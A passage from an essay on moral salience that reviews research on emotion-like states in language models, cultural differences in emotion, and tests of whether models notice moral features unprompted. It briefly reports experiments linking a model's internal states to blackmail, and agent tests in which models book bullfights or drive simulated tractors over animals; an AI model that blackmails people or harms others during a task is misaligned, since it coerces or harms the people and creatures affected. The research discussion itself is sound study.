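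Models also represent moral concepts. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used short descriptions of moral violations to find directions corresponding to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in two small models. They then checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. Steering along these directions shifted the models' moral answers predictably.

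A model might therefore register that something is unfair without using its "angry" vector, which would be closer to Barbara Herman's learned rules than to de Sousa's emotions. To find out, researchers could weaken "angry" and related vectors, repeat the request about the mobile game, and see whether the model still recognised that it would exploit the players. If it did, those vectors would not be necessary for noticing the exploitation, though some other state in the model might serve the same function. If it no longer noticed the exploitation but could still explain what exploitation is, the case that noticing depends on emotion would be much stronger.

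### In what sense such a model is affectless

A system is affectless in the stronger sense if nothing in it functions like an emotion, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not fit that description. Its emotion vectors clearly incline it to act, and they respond to what is at stake even when the wording is neutral or cheerful. A few examples suggest that they also affect which features of a situation it mentions in its answers.

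There is less evidence that the vectors keep features salient or interrupt what the model is doing. The model can keep an emotion relevant by drawing on earlier text, without staying in one emotional state throughout. These experiments also don't show a vector interrupting a task because of something the task did not require the model to notice. The "surprised" vector became active when a user referred to a missing attachment, but the model needed that attachment to do what the user had asked.

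Only the experiments on Sonnet 4.5 link emotion vectors to decisions as serious as blackmail, and Anthropic ran them on its own model. The work on smaller models supports the narrower claim that language models represent emotions and use those representations. It is therefore safer to say that some current models have states that serve some of the functions of emotion than to say that language models in general lack affect.

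This makes language models a less clear test of de Sousa's view than they first seemed. A model that notices the slighted colleague in the meeting may do so partly through something that functions like unease. If it misses her, the wrong emotion vector may have been active, or the right one may have been too weak to affect the answer, so the miss may not be due to a lack of emotion.

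## Whose sense of what matters: cultural variation and what models learn

Almost everyone agrees that an overdose is alarming, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 could learn that from nearly anyone's writing. People disagree much more about what is insulting, disrespectful or disgusting. A model that learns from human writing may therefore learn only some people's reactions, or a mixture that matches nobody's.

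### Insults, flags and words for grief

*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) reports three experiments on white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the northern or southern United States. In the first, 83 students each walked down a narrow corridor. A man working for the researchers bumped into about half of them and called each one an "asshole", while observers watched their faces. Among the insulted northerners, 65 per cent looked more amused than angry, while 85 per cent of the insulted southerners looked at least as angry as amused.

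The students then wrote an ending to a story in which a man tries to kiss someone else's fiancée. Of the insulted southerners' endings, 75 per cent included violence or a threat of it, compared with 20 per cent of the other southerners'. Among northerners, the figures were 41 per cent for those who had been insulted and 55 per cent for the others. But the insulted southerners did not see more anger in photographs of faces, so the insult seems to have prepared them for another affront without making them hostile in general.

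In the second experiment, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose by 79 per cent in insulted southerners and 42 per cent in southerners who were not insulted, while the insult made little difference to northerners. In the third, a very large man walked straight at each student down a corridor too narrow for two. Insulted southerners let him get within about a metre before giving way, whereas other southerners stepped aside at nearly three metres. Southerners also expected witnesses to the insult to think them less manly, but did not rate themselves as less manly.

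The evidence is weaker for feelings than for behaviour. Observers' ratings of anger and amusement were inconsistent in the last two experiments, perhaps because the students were chewing gum and had to keep quiet. Still, the two groups clearly took the same insult differently. On de Sousa's account, they had learned their anger from different paradigm scenarios.

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, looked at acts that offend people without hurting anyone. They interviewed 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and Recife. In one story, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. The interviewers asked whether a country where people often did such things had a bad custom, which would make the act wrong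 everywhere and not just unusual. The table shows how often adults said yes, averaged over five stories:

| City | Poorer adults | University students |
|---|---|---|
| Recife | 70% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre | 64% | 29% |
| Philadelphia | 63% | 14% |

Social class mattered far more than country, as Haidt has since emphasised. In Philadelphia the poorer adults were all Black and the students all white, so the gap between them may not be due to class alone. But everyone interviewed in Porto Alegre was white, and the gap was large there too.

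The Philadelphia students said that seeing these acts would bother them in 65 per cent of cases, more often than the students in either Brazilian city. Yet they were the least likely to call the acts wrong everywhere. Disgust apparently made the acts stand out to them, but not as *morally* important. How much a feeling contributes to moral salience therefore depends partly on whether people have learned to treat it as moral.

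Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, compared the meanings of emotion words using a database of 2,474 languages. They looked for single words that cover two concepts. Persian, for example, has a word for both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one for both grief and anxiety. For each of 20 language families, they worked out which of 24 emotion concepts clustered together. They then measured how closely the families' clusters matched, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement averaged only 0.09 for emotions, compared with 0.35 for colours, and was higher between families that were geographically closer. But nearly everywhere, the clusters separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions, and agitated from calm ones.

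These studies concern which events arouse an emotion, what people conclude from it and how they name it. Cultures also differ in which emotions people value. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that Western cultures favour excitement and East Asian cultures favour calm. Someone who values calm may still anger easily, and neither trait shows what that person notices. Cohen and Haidt could not measure noticing either, because Cohen's participants could not miss being bumped and sworn at, and Haidt's interviewers drew attention to the flag in the bathroom by describing it.

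### Whether the emotions themselves differ

Some theorists think everyone shares a few basic emotions and that cultures differ mainly in what triggers them. In early research by the psychologist Paul Ekman, people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea matched facial expressions to emotional situations about as well as North Americans did. On this view, the northern students could feel the same anger as the southerners, but a bump in a corridor didn't trigger it.

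Elliot Turiel and his colleagues made a similar argument about moral concern. The anthropologist Richard Shweder had found that people in Bhubaneswar, India, thought it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish, which Americans saw as a matter of custom. Turiel's group pointed out that people there believed fish would arouse the widow sexually and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. In the group's view, they were condemning a kind of betrayal, which Americans condemn too. Haidt and colleagues chose harmless acts partly to meet this objection. When they counted only cases that a person had called both harmless and offensive, poorer adults in Recife still said the act was wrong everywhere 76 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the Philadelphia students. Different beliefs about harm therefore do not explain the whole difference.

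Barrett and the social psychologist Batja Mesquita think that people with different emotion concepts have different emotions, not the same emotions with different triggers. Mesquita presents this view in *Between Us: How Cultures Create Emotions* (2022).

The evidence from languages gives each view some support. The variation is large and follows geography, as we would expect if people learn emotion concepts from their neighbours. The shared division by pleasantness and agitation suggests a common basis, but a more limited one than a set of ready-made emotions, and constructionists also predict this division. Words are also an imperfect guide to feelings. English speakers use "sorry" for both regret and pity, yet they rarely confuse the two.

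What a language model would have to learn about emotions depends on the disputed question of whether they are the same in every culture. If they are, it needs to learn only what triggers them in each culture. If they differ, a model that treats a Japanese word as simply meaning "shame" may be wrong about what the emotion concerns and what people do when they feel it.

### Models in several languages

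Early studies found that language models reflected mainly Western reactions. Atari and colleagues reported in 2023 that models' answers to psychological tests most resembled those of people in Western, educated societies. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, found that training one model on several languages moved emotion words closer to their English equivalents. They measured how far each of 271 emotion words lay from the others inside a model, then correlated these distances across languages. When one multilingual model replaced a separate model for each language, the correlation with English rose from .06 to .49 for Japanese, from .22 to .63 for Spanish, and from .21 to .44 for Chinese.

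Part of that rise may have occurred because the separate models learned from different kinds of text. Translation also removed some distinctions, since the 271 English words became only 210 different Chinese ones.

Havaldar and colleagues also asked GPT-4 how it would feel about confronting a friend in the friend's home. When the question was in English and said "You live in Japan", the model answered that it would feel nervous. When the question was in Japanese, it answered that confronting the friend would be fun and exciting. The researchers treat the Japanese answer as culturally inappropriate, which it is if the question is about a quarrel. But the Japanese verb they used can also describe a contest, so GPT-4 may have answered as if the question were about a game. Only two people judged the answers in each language.

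The example shows why it matters whether a researcher indicates a culture by name or by language. Naming Japan tests what a model has learned about Japanese people, while asking in Japanese without naming a country tests which reactions the model produces by default when it responds to them.

In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on everyday scenes that may evoke different emotions in different cultures. White lanterns, for example, suggest mourning in much of East Asia but may look peaceful or festive elsewhere. At least five native speakers of each of seven languages chose one of 14 emotions for each scene, and the majority answer counted as correct. On scenes described only in text, the best model averaged 47 per cent accuracy, and 15 of the 17 did best in English. Prompting in the local language could lower accuracy. On Japanese scenes with pictures,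 Google's Gemma 3 27B was right 30 per cent of the time with Japanese prompts, 44 per cent with English ones and 39 per cent with Arabic ones.

Random guessing would score about 7 per cent, so the models had learned something about each culture. A native speaker would not score 100 per cent either, because native speakers sometimes disagree with the majority. The way Dai and colleagues chose the scenes is a bigger problem. They kept only scenes for which three language models had predicted different emotions in different languages. This removed every scene where people's reactions differ across cultures but the models predicted the same emotion in every language, and those would be the models' most serious errors.

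Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared six models with 598 people who had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans said they would express "engaging" emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, more than "disengaging" ones, such as pride and anger. European Americans said the reverse. The models answered the same questions while playing a person from Mexico, Chile or the United States. All six wrongly had European Americans, probably the group most covered in their training data, express engaging emotions more than disengaging ones.

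For Mexico and Chile, the researchers gave the prompts in Spanish and then in English, and every model matched the human results better in English. When the researchers asked directly which group was more expressive overall, four models correctly chose the Latin Americans, although their ratings had not shown this difference. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the models already contained this information and that the ratings had failed to bring it out. But the other two models had shown the difference in their ratings and got the direct question wrong, so some of these answers may reflect the format of the question more than settled knowledge.

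The language of a prompt also changes which emotions models present as ideal, though not always in the way psychology research predicts. According to *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), models used more words for excited, happy states in English than in Chinese, which fits the research on people. But they also rated calm states as more ideal in English, contrary to that research. Prompting in English may simply have led the models to favor pleasant feelings of every sort.

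Developers have released stronger models since most of these tests, so the gaps may have narrowed. The tests are also only indirect evidence of what a model would pick out in a scene, because they measure whether it can predict or express an emotion.

### Text, raters and what goes without saying

The mix of training text is the most obvious cause, and it is consistent with the bias towards English in Havaldar's results. But a shortage of text cannot explain why all six models misjudged European Americans.

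Training on people's preferences might explain that. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the models especially exaggerated positive engaging emotions, such as friendly feelings, and that raters may reward answers that sound warm. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the study did not compare models before and after that training. Sonnet 4.5 became gloomier after such training, so post-training does not always make a model more cheerful.

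Raters could affect salience in the same way, for instance by marking down answers that dwell on a person's age. To isolate this effect, a developer could train two copies of one model, each on ratings from people in a different country, and compare what each copy mentions.

A less obvious cause is that some of what people notice is too familiar for them to write down. In a family where everyone greets the grandmother first, the family is unlikely to record the custom, but a visitor might. This could help explain why English prompts worked better for Mexico and Chile, because Spanish-speaking writers can take for granted customs that someone writing for foreigners has to explain. If so, adding more local text would teach a model less than one might expect about what local people find salient.

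### A correction at lunch

Imagine a family meeting their daughter's future in-laws for the first time, over lunch. Her 78-year-old grandfather tells the guests how he opened his shop in 1971. His 22-year-old grandson interrupts: "It was 1974. You always get that wrong." The grandson is right. The grandfather smiles, stops talking and passes the bread.

Haidt and colleagues describe Shweder's distinction between an ethics of autonomy, concerned with harm, rights and justice, and an ethics of community, concerned with duty, respect and the roles that come with age or position. Cohen's work on honour suggests a further concern with reputation. These concerns would probably bring different features forward:

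| Main concern | What stands out | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and rights | The grandson's tone, and whether the grandfather is hurt | That the boy's parents said nothing |
| Duties of age and role | The interruption, the difference in age, and the parents' silence | That the grandson was right |
| Reputation | That the guests heard, and that the grandfather did not answer back | That the grandfather may not mind |

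The grandfather's smile could reassure an observer concerned with harm, while someone concerned with reputation might think he is hiding embarrassment. The table simplifies, since most people have all three concerns to some degree. Even in Cohen's experiments, the presence of a witness changed what southerners thought the witness believed about them, but had little consistent effect on their other reactions.

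If someone asks a current model what matters morally in this story, it will probably mention the tone, the guests and the grandfather's age. A harder test would be to ask the model for a two-sentence summary of the lunch, in several languages, and see which details it keeps. The researcher should leave out names, because a name can suggest a culture. The story also shouldn't come from a ready-made list of moral themes, since the list behind MORPH-1K is largely Western.

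### Whether a mixture is anyone's

Poorer adults in Philadelphia said 63 per cent of the time that the harmless acts were wrong everywhere, while students said so 14 per cent of the time. The average, 38.5 per cent, describes neither group. Telling a model that the user is American would not indicate which group the user belongs to.

Averaging can also remove a feature altogether. Suppose half of observers give the grandfather's age 60 points out of 100 for importance, the other half give it 10, and people mention only features they give at least 40. Half of the observers will mention his age, but a model that gives it the average of 35 points and uses the same threshold will never mention it.

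A language model need not average in this way. One that had learned only to predict text could mention the grandfather's age in about half its answers, as people do. But the models that Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested varied much less than people. The researchers calculated an effective number of ratings, exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is the share of answers at each point of a six-point scale. If half the answers are 5, a quarter are 4 and a quarter are 6, the result is about 2.8. The effective number was 4.9 for people in the United States and averaged 2.8 for models playing Americans. This comparison is a little unfair, because each model played the same briefly described person every time, whereas the participants were all different. But the models' ratings also correlated more strongly with one another's (.72) than with people's (.47), which suggests that the models converged on a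 pattern of their own rather than any group's.

The breadth of a model's training data could still help correct some blind spots. De Sousa recommended testing an emotion against the widest possible range of scenarios, and the training data describes far more of them than any person has lived through. A model could help the grandson see that his parents may have been embarrassed in front of the guests, even if his grandfather wasn't.

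To do this, the model has to use what it has read, and current evidence on whether it can is discouraging. *ArtECulture* (2026) tested whether models could predict how people from different cultures would feel about artworks. Asking one model to reason from its own knowledge raised its accuracy by only 0.74 percentage points and lowered it for Arabic. Giving models relevant cultural information helped more, and training them on examples of the task helped most.

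Predicting a group's reactions is also different from knowing which reactions are right. The concern with honour that draws attention to the grandfather's humiliation can make violence seem a fitting answer to a rude remark. A model that learns from more cultures will pick up more of their prejudices as well as their insights, and counting how many people share a reaction will not separate the two.

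What people have written also limits the breadth of what a model learns. Many of the 2,474 languages in Jackson's database have very little text, so a model learns about their speakers' reactions mostly from what outsiders have written.

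## Whether learned patterns extend to new moral situations

Even a model trained on every community's writing would sometimes encounter a situation nobody has written about. How well its learned patterns apply probably depends on what is new about the situation.

### Three ways a situation can be new

A situation can combine familiar features in a new way. Suppose an infertile man asks his father to donate sperm so that he and his wife can have a baby. This sounds a little like incest, though nobody has sex with a relative and the baby's genetic parents are not related to each other. The important questions are more ordinary, such as whether the wife really agrees and whether anyone will tell the child that the man raising her is also her half-brother.

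A situation can also contain a familiar feature in an unfamiliar form. Suppose a company uses a program to write its meeting minutes. The program transcribes one engineer's accent poorly and leaves out most of what she says. Her colleagues listen to her politely, but after six months the minutes contain none of her objections, and a director who reads only the minutes thinks she contributes nothing. People know that silencing someone is wrong, but they usually recognise it by an interruption, a sneer or a lowered gaze, none of which occurs here.

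Finally, the right choice in a situation can depend on a feature that nobody has yet treated as mattering. Nobody can give a current example, because anyone who offers one is already treating the feature as mattering. The closest available example is a feature that was new to a particular group. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, the white people who raised Huck give no weight to an enslaved man's wish to live with his own children. The man himself does give it weight, so this feature is new only relative to what Huck has learned. For a language model, a feature would be new relative to its training text.

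### Huck's sympathy for Jim

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, uses Huck to show how sympathy can conflict with a bad morality. Huck has helped Jim escape from his owner, Miss Watson. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience torments him for wronging Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. Jim says that if he can't buy his children, he will steal them. Huck is horrified and sets off in a canoe to turn him in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck says he is white.

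Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favour giving Jim up. Huck has only a feeling against it, and he thinks he is weak and wicked to give in to that feeling. Yet he does the right thing, and nothing he had learned about slavery would have led him to it. This is the best case for the view that emotion can take people beyond the patterns they have learned.

Huck's sympathy for Jim changes what he does, but it doesn't lead him to see what is wrong with slavery. Jim's hopes are salient to him, but he does not find them *morally* salient, much as Haidt's Philadelphia students were bothered by acts that they didn't call wrong. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) argues, against James Montmarquet, that Huck still deserves praise. Montmarquet thinks he doesn't, because Huck never believes that he should help Jim.

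Jim also mentions friendship and a kept promise, which Huck presumably already valued in other people. So Huck's sympathy may have been an old response that he extended to someone his neighbours thought it did not apply to. A learner without feelings could in principle do the same, if it had learned what friends owe each other and did not apply the neighbours' exception. Huck is also a fictional character, and Twain, who published the book in the 1880s, after the abolition of slavery, could make sure that Huck's feelings were on the right side.

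Bennett's other examples are real people whose sympathies did not correct their bad principles. Heinrich Himmler told SS generals that it was glorious to have stayed decent while carrying out mass murder. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor put down to inner conflict, but he went on with the killing. The theologian Jonathan Edwards seems to have had little sympathy to overcome, since he thought the saints in heaven would rejoice at the sight of the damned. Bennett concludes that people should check their principles against their sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when the First World War turned him against the idea that it is sweet to die for one's country. But Bennett does not think people should always follow their sympathies. For example, a mother may be wrong to send a doctor away because her sick child is screaming at him.

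### Where sympathy gives out

Sympathy also extends poorly to large numbers of people. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a university five dollars each to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Some letters described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and included her picture. Others gave statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people. Half the participants first read a short explanation that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics.

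| Average donation | Rokia | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| After the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent by making them less generous to Rokia, without making them significantly more generous to anyone else. In another of the studies, people gave $2.38 when they read only about Rokia and $1.43 when they also read the statistics, even though the second letter contained every reason to give that the first did.

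The identifiable victim effect is the preference for helping one identified person over many unidentified ones. Small and colleagues attribute it to sympathy, but their evidence is mixed. In the first study, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics, although their feelings predicted their donations better. Some participants may also have thought that a few dollars could change one girl's life but would make no difference to millions. The effect may also be small. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of about .05, and a large replication of the Rokia studies in 2023 did not find the effect.

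*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* cites research in which compassion began to wane when the number of victims rose from one to two. The psychologist Paul Bloom draws on findings like these in *Against Empathy* (2016). He compares empathy, by which he means feeling what someone else feels, to a spotlight that picks out a few people, usually attractive or familiar ones, and leaves everyone else in the dark. He would rather people relied on reasoning and a more detached concern for others. That concern may well be an emotion too, so his argument applies only to some emotions, but it does count against relying on sympathy like Huck's in new cases. Huck had spent weeks on a raft with Jim and might have felt nothing for a thousand strangers.

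A language model could avoid these failures if it had learned to count lives, or it could learn them from people who don't count lives. Models have evidently picked up at least one similar bias. People tend to think better of someone's character after learning that the person has been wronged. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models generally did this at least as much as people. On a nine-point scale, DeepSeek V3.1 raised its rating of the victim by 0.5, close to the human result, and Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its rating by 1.9.

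### The argument that inherited patterns must fail

Someone might accept all this and still think that a model's inherited salience patterns are bound to fail where Huck succeeded. The argument would go roughly as follows:

1. A language model learns what matters from text and from people's ratings, which record what people already found salient.
2. A new situation resembles many old ones, so something has to settle which resemblance counts.
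3. In people, concern for someone or something settles this.
4. A language model has no concerns.
5. Therefore nothing settles what is salient to a model in a new situation, and it will pick out the right features only by luck.

The first step is only partly true. Writers also record things they did not find morally important. A slaveholder's account book might list a mother and her son as sold to different buyers, because the prices mattered to him. People have also written about how they changed their minds, as Owen did, so a model learns from many examples of people revising their sense of what matters, as well as from the views they reached.

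The engineer's situation shows why the second step is right. It resembles cases where people talk over a colleague, but also cases where software makes a mistake, which most people treat as a nuisance. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence that this kind of problem is hard for models. Researchers trained models to label situations by the moral concern involved. The models learned their training examples almost perfectly but did much worse on others, and this gap was far larger than when they learned to tell positive from negative reviews. The researchers' explanation is that situations with very different meanings can share a moral label. For example, descriptions of throwing a child out of his own birthday party and faking a friend's signature share few words, but both acts are betrayals of a sort.

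One reply is that learning from enough cases may settle which resemblance counts. A model that predicts millions of stories about people left off guest lists, shouted down or cut out of decisions will do better if it represents what the stories share, which is that someone loses a say in something that affects them. It could then recognise the same loss in the minutes. This is plausible for new combinations of features and for familiar features in new forms. It is less plausible for features that nobody has treated as mattering, because nothing in the training text would distinguish them from irrelevant details such as the colour of the engineer's pen.

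The third step is true of Huck but not of most people, who know that slavery is wrong because others told them and may never have felt anything in particular about it. Even Huck needed Jim to call after him. People often discover that something matters when someone it hurts complains, and a model can read complaints too. So someone may have to feel concern, but it could be Jim or the engineer rather than the learner. The learner only has to take the complaint seriously, which Huck's neighbours failed to do despite having feelings.

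The philosopher Peter Railton gives feeling a larger role. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), he argues that emotional responses come from a flexible learning system that estimates how good or bad things will be, compares these estimates with what happens, and revises them. If he is right, a person in a new situation can draw on estimates corrected by many past surprises, which are more useful than a stored reaction. This helps explain how Huck could come to care about Jim after weeks of finding him kind. But a machine can also learn by correcting its estimates, provided it has some standard for judging whether an outcome is better or worse than estimated.

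The fourth step depends on that standard. Training can give a model a standing aim, and *MoralReason* (2025) describes an attempt to do so. Researchers trained models to apply one moral theory consistently, using 680 ambiguous moral scenarios with reasoning written from the standpoint of particular theories. On scenarios unlike those in training, a score for agreement with the theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on well-being, and by 0.450 for deontology, which judges them by duties. A model trained this way does have a standard for deciding which resemblance counts. A utilitarian model would compare the minutes with other cases in which someone ends up worse off, whether a person or a program was responsible.

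An aim of this kind still leaves open how much each person's well-being counts. Slaveholders could have claimed to promote everybody's well-being while counting Jim's for very little. Some people would also say that an aim is a concern only if the system itself has something to lose, and others would point to the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a possible beginning of concern. But the argument requires only that something determine which resemblance counts, so it doesn't matter much whether we call it an aim or a concern.

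The argument therefore does not prove that models must go wrong in new situations, but it gives good reason to doubt that they will identify features that nobody has treated as mattering. People rarely identify such features either. Researchers have to test by experiment how models handle the other two kinds of novelty.

### Telling competence from imitation

People who study these models disagree sharply about what they can do. IBM's *The AI ethics illusion* quotes the legal scholar Jake Okechukwu Effoduh, who says that what looks like moral reasoning comes from "statistical pattern formation" during training. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* claims that capable models by all appearances have the perceptual abilities that moral skill requires, and invites readers to check by asking one about any moral problem. Neither argument settles whether models can handle new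 moral situations. A capacity that began as pattern formation might still extend to new cases. And a reader who asks about a moral problem has already noticed it, so the answer doesn't show whether the model would have noticed it unprompted.

The philosopher Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities set out a better approach in *Nature* in February 2026. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham's UAB Reporter (2026), they distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them based on morally relevant considerations. OKdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* compares performance without competence to a student copying the right exam answer from a classmate. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling the two apart the facsimile problem.

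They propose testing models on cases that are unlikely to be in the training data and that invite a wrong answer. Their example is a father who donates sperm to his son. A model that condemns the donation as incest may be reacting to words associated with a taboo. They also recommend changing one detail at a time, including both details that matter and details that don't. For instance, telling a lie to arrange a surprise party is usually acceptable, but the day of the week on which someone lies makes no moral difference. Finally, they want researchers to vary the format of each question, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

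For the sperm donation, a researcher might write one version in which the wife agrees, another in which she knows nothing about it, and a third in which the clinic paints its waiting room blue. A competent model should object strongly to the secrecy and treat the color of the waiting room as irrelevant. If it gave much the same answer to all three, its answer would probably not depend on what matters in the case.

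The philosopher Joshua May, one of Haas's co-authors, told UAB Reporter that he does not think current systems are morally competent, though future ones might be. The proposed tests do not assume this, and if a model passed enough of them, there would be good reason to consider it morally competent whether or not it felt anything. A practical problem is that each example stops being unfamiliar once it is published. Newspapers have now discussed the sperm donation example, so future models may just reproduce answers from their training data.

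In these tests, researchers also ask the model for a moral judgement, but people in real situations are seldom asked for one. The director who reads the minutes wants to know when the product will be ready, and nobody asks him whether anything in them is morally wrong.

### Noticing without being asked

Tests of whether models notice a moral feature during another task are still rare. *EEFA* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI agents, argues that ethics tests have models label scenarios instead of acting in them, while safety tests check whether someone can get a model to do explicit harm. Neither kind of test shows how a model behaves during ordinary work.

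*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) comes closest to testing whether learned patterns extend to new moral situations. The model plays a travel agent that can search for experiences, read their details, check availability and buy tickets. In one scenario, a customer is looking forward to a trip to Seville and doesn't mention animals. The model finds seven options. A bullfight matches the request best, but at least one alternative avoids exploiting animals. Across 13 such scenarios, none of the ten models tested avoided animal exploitation more often than the 65 per cent expected from choosing at random. When the instructions named animal welfare as one of the company's values, without saying what to book, the models avoided exploitation 17 to 77 percentage points more often.

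Bullfighting is one of the most familiar topics in animal ethics, so the novelty of the moral question does not explain why these models failed. If asked, they could surely have said what was wrong with a bullfight. They may not have noticed that the question arose while they were matching a request. Or they may have noticed and decided that a customer's legal choice was not theirs to overrule, as many human travel agents would. The booking alone does not show which explanation is right. Naming the company's values could have corrected the first problem by drawing attention to the animals, or the second by giving the agent permission to act.

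*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) removes some of this uncertainty by putting the animals directly in the model's way. Nine models drive tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal such as a pig blocks the route, the tractor stops, and the model has to choose between driving over it, which uses no extra fuel, and going around it, which usually uses 2 units from a supply of about 200. In one version of the instructions, the crew's score depends partly on "morality", which the instructions leave undefined. The other version doesn't mention morality.

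The researchers compared six models with reasoning switched on. When the instructions mentioned morality, five of the six drove the tractor over fewer than 6 per cent of the animals. When the instructions left morality out, all six drove over more than 84 per cent. They avoided nearly every rock, which would have damaged the tractor, so they could use the controls. The researchers never told the models that animals mattered, but the models inferred it once they had a reason to consider morality, much as some psychopathic people show empathy when a researcher asks for it.

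The instruction's effect was easily disrupted. Adding four points about how the tractor works raised the rate from 3 to 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4 to 39 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. One model's response mentioned the rabbit, but mentioned harm only in relation to the tractor: "Rabbit ahead, driving through, no harm to tractor".

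Brazilek and colleagues point out that their farm test measures whether a model will give something up to spare an animal it has been shown, whereas the travel test measures whether it mentions a harm without being prompted. Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel test and worst on the farm test. In the farm test, all nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. The researchers suspect that the models were protecting the farmer's property. If so, the models treated ownership as the relevant similarity between animals, although a boar can presumably suffer as much as a pig.

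The farm is plainly a game, though the instructions say to treat it as real, and people playing a video game might flatten the animals too. Brazilek and colleagues tested no people, and Brazilek also led the travel study, so the two studies are not independent. Together they are still the best evidence so far that current models can identify what matters when prompted to consider it, but otherwise often act as if it did not matter. Better performance on lists of moral features, such as those Kilov and colleagues collected, would not show that this gap had closed.

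### What would settle the question

Neither of these tests involves a new moral feature, and Haas's new cases do not test noticing. A more demanding experiment would test whether a model notices a new moral feature. Researchers could give a model six months of recordings along with the program's minutes, ask it to summarise how the project's delivery date had changed, and see whether it mentions, without prompting, that the engineer's warnings are missing from the minutes. In a second version, the program would drop the same number of remarks at random from everybody. A model that raised the matter only in the first version would be responding to what had happened to the engineer, not just to errors in the minutes. People should do the same task, since many of them might also miss the omission.

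If models did this reliably across many unfamiliar situations, that would be strong evidence that learned patterns extend to familiar features in new forms. Failure would be most informative if it continued as models improved at everything else, and if people who reported feeling uneasy succeeded at the same work and others didn't.

Repeating the task with a model's emotion vectors weakened could help show what applying learned patterns to new cases depends on. If the model still detected familiar wrongs but no longer detected unfamiliar ones, that would support the view that people and models rely on something like concern to recognize wrongs beyond the cases they have learned. If it still detected both, abstraction from many cases would look like the better explanation.

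It is much harder to test whether a model can identify morally relevant features that nobody has treated as mattering. A developer could train a model only on text from before some moral change, leaving out the reformers who argued for it, and see whether the model raised the same consideration they did. But a model that suggested hundreds of new considerations would probably include that one by chance. The model would have to rank it near the top, above irrelevant details, without information about how the argument turned out.
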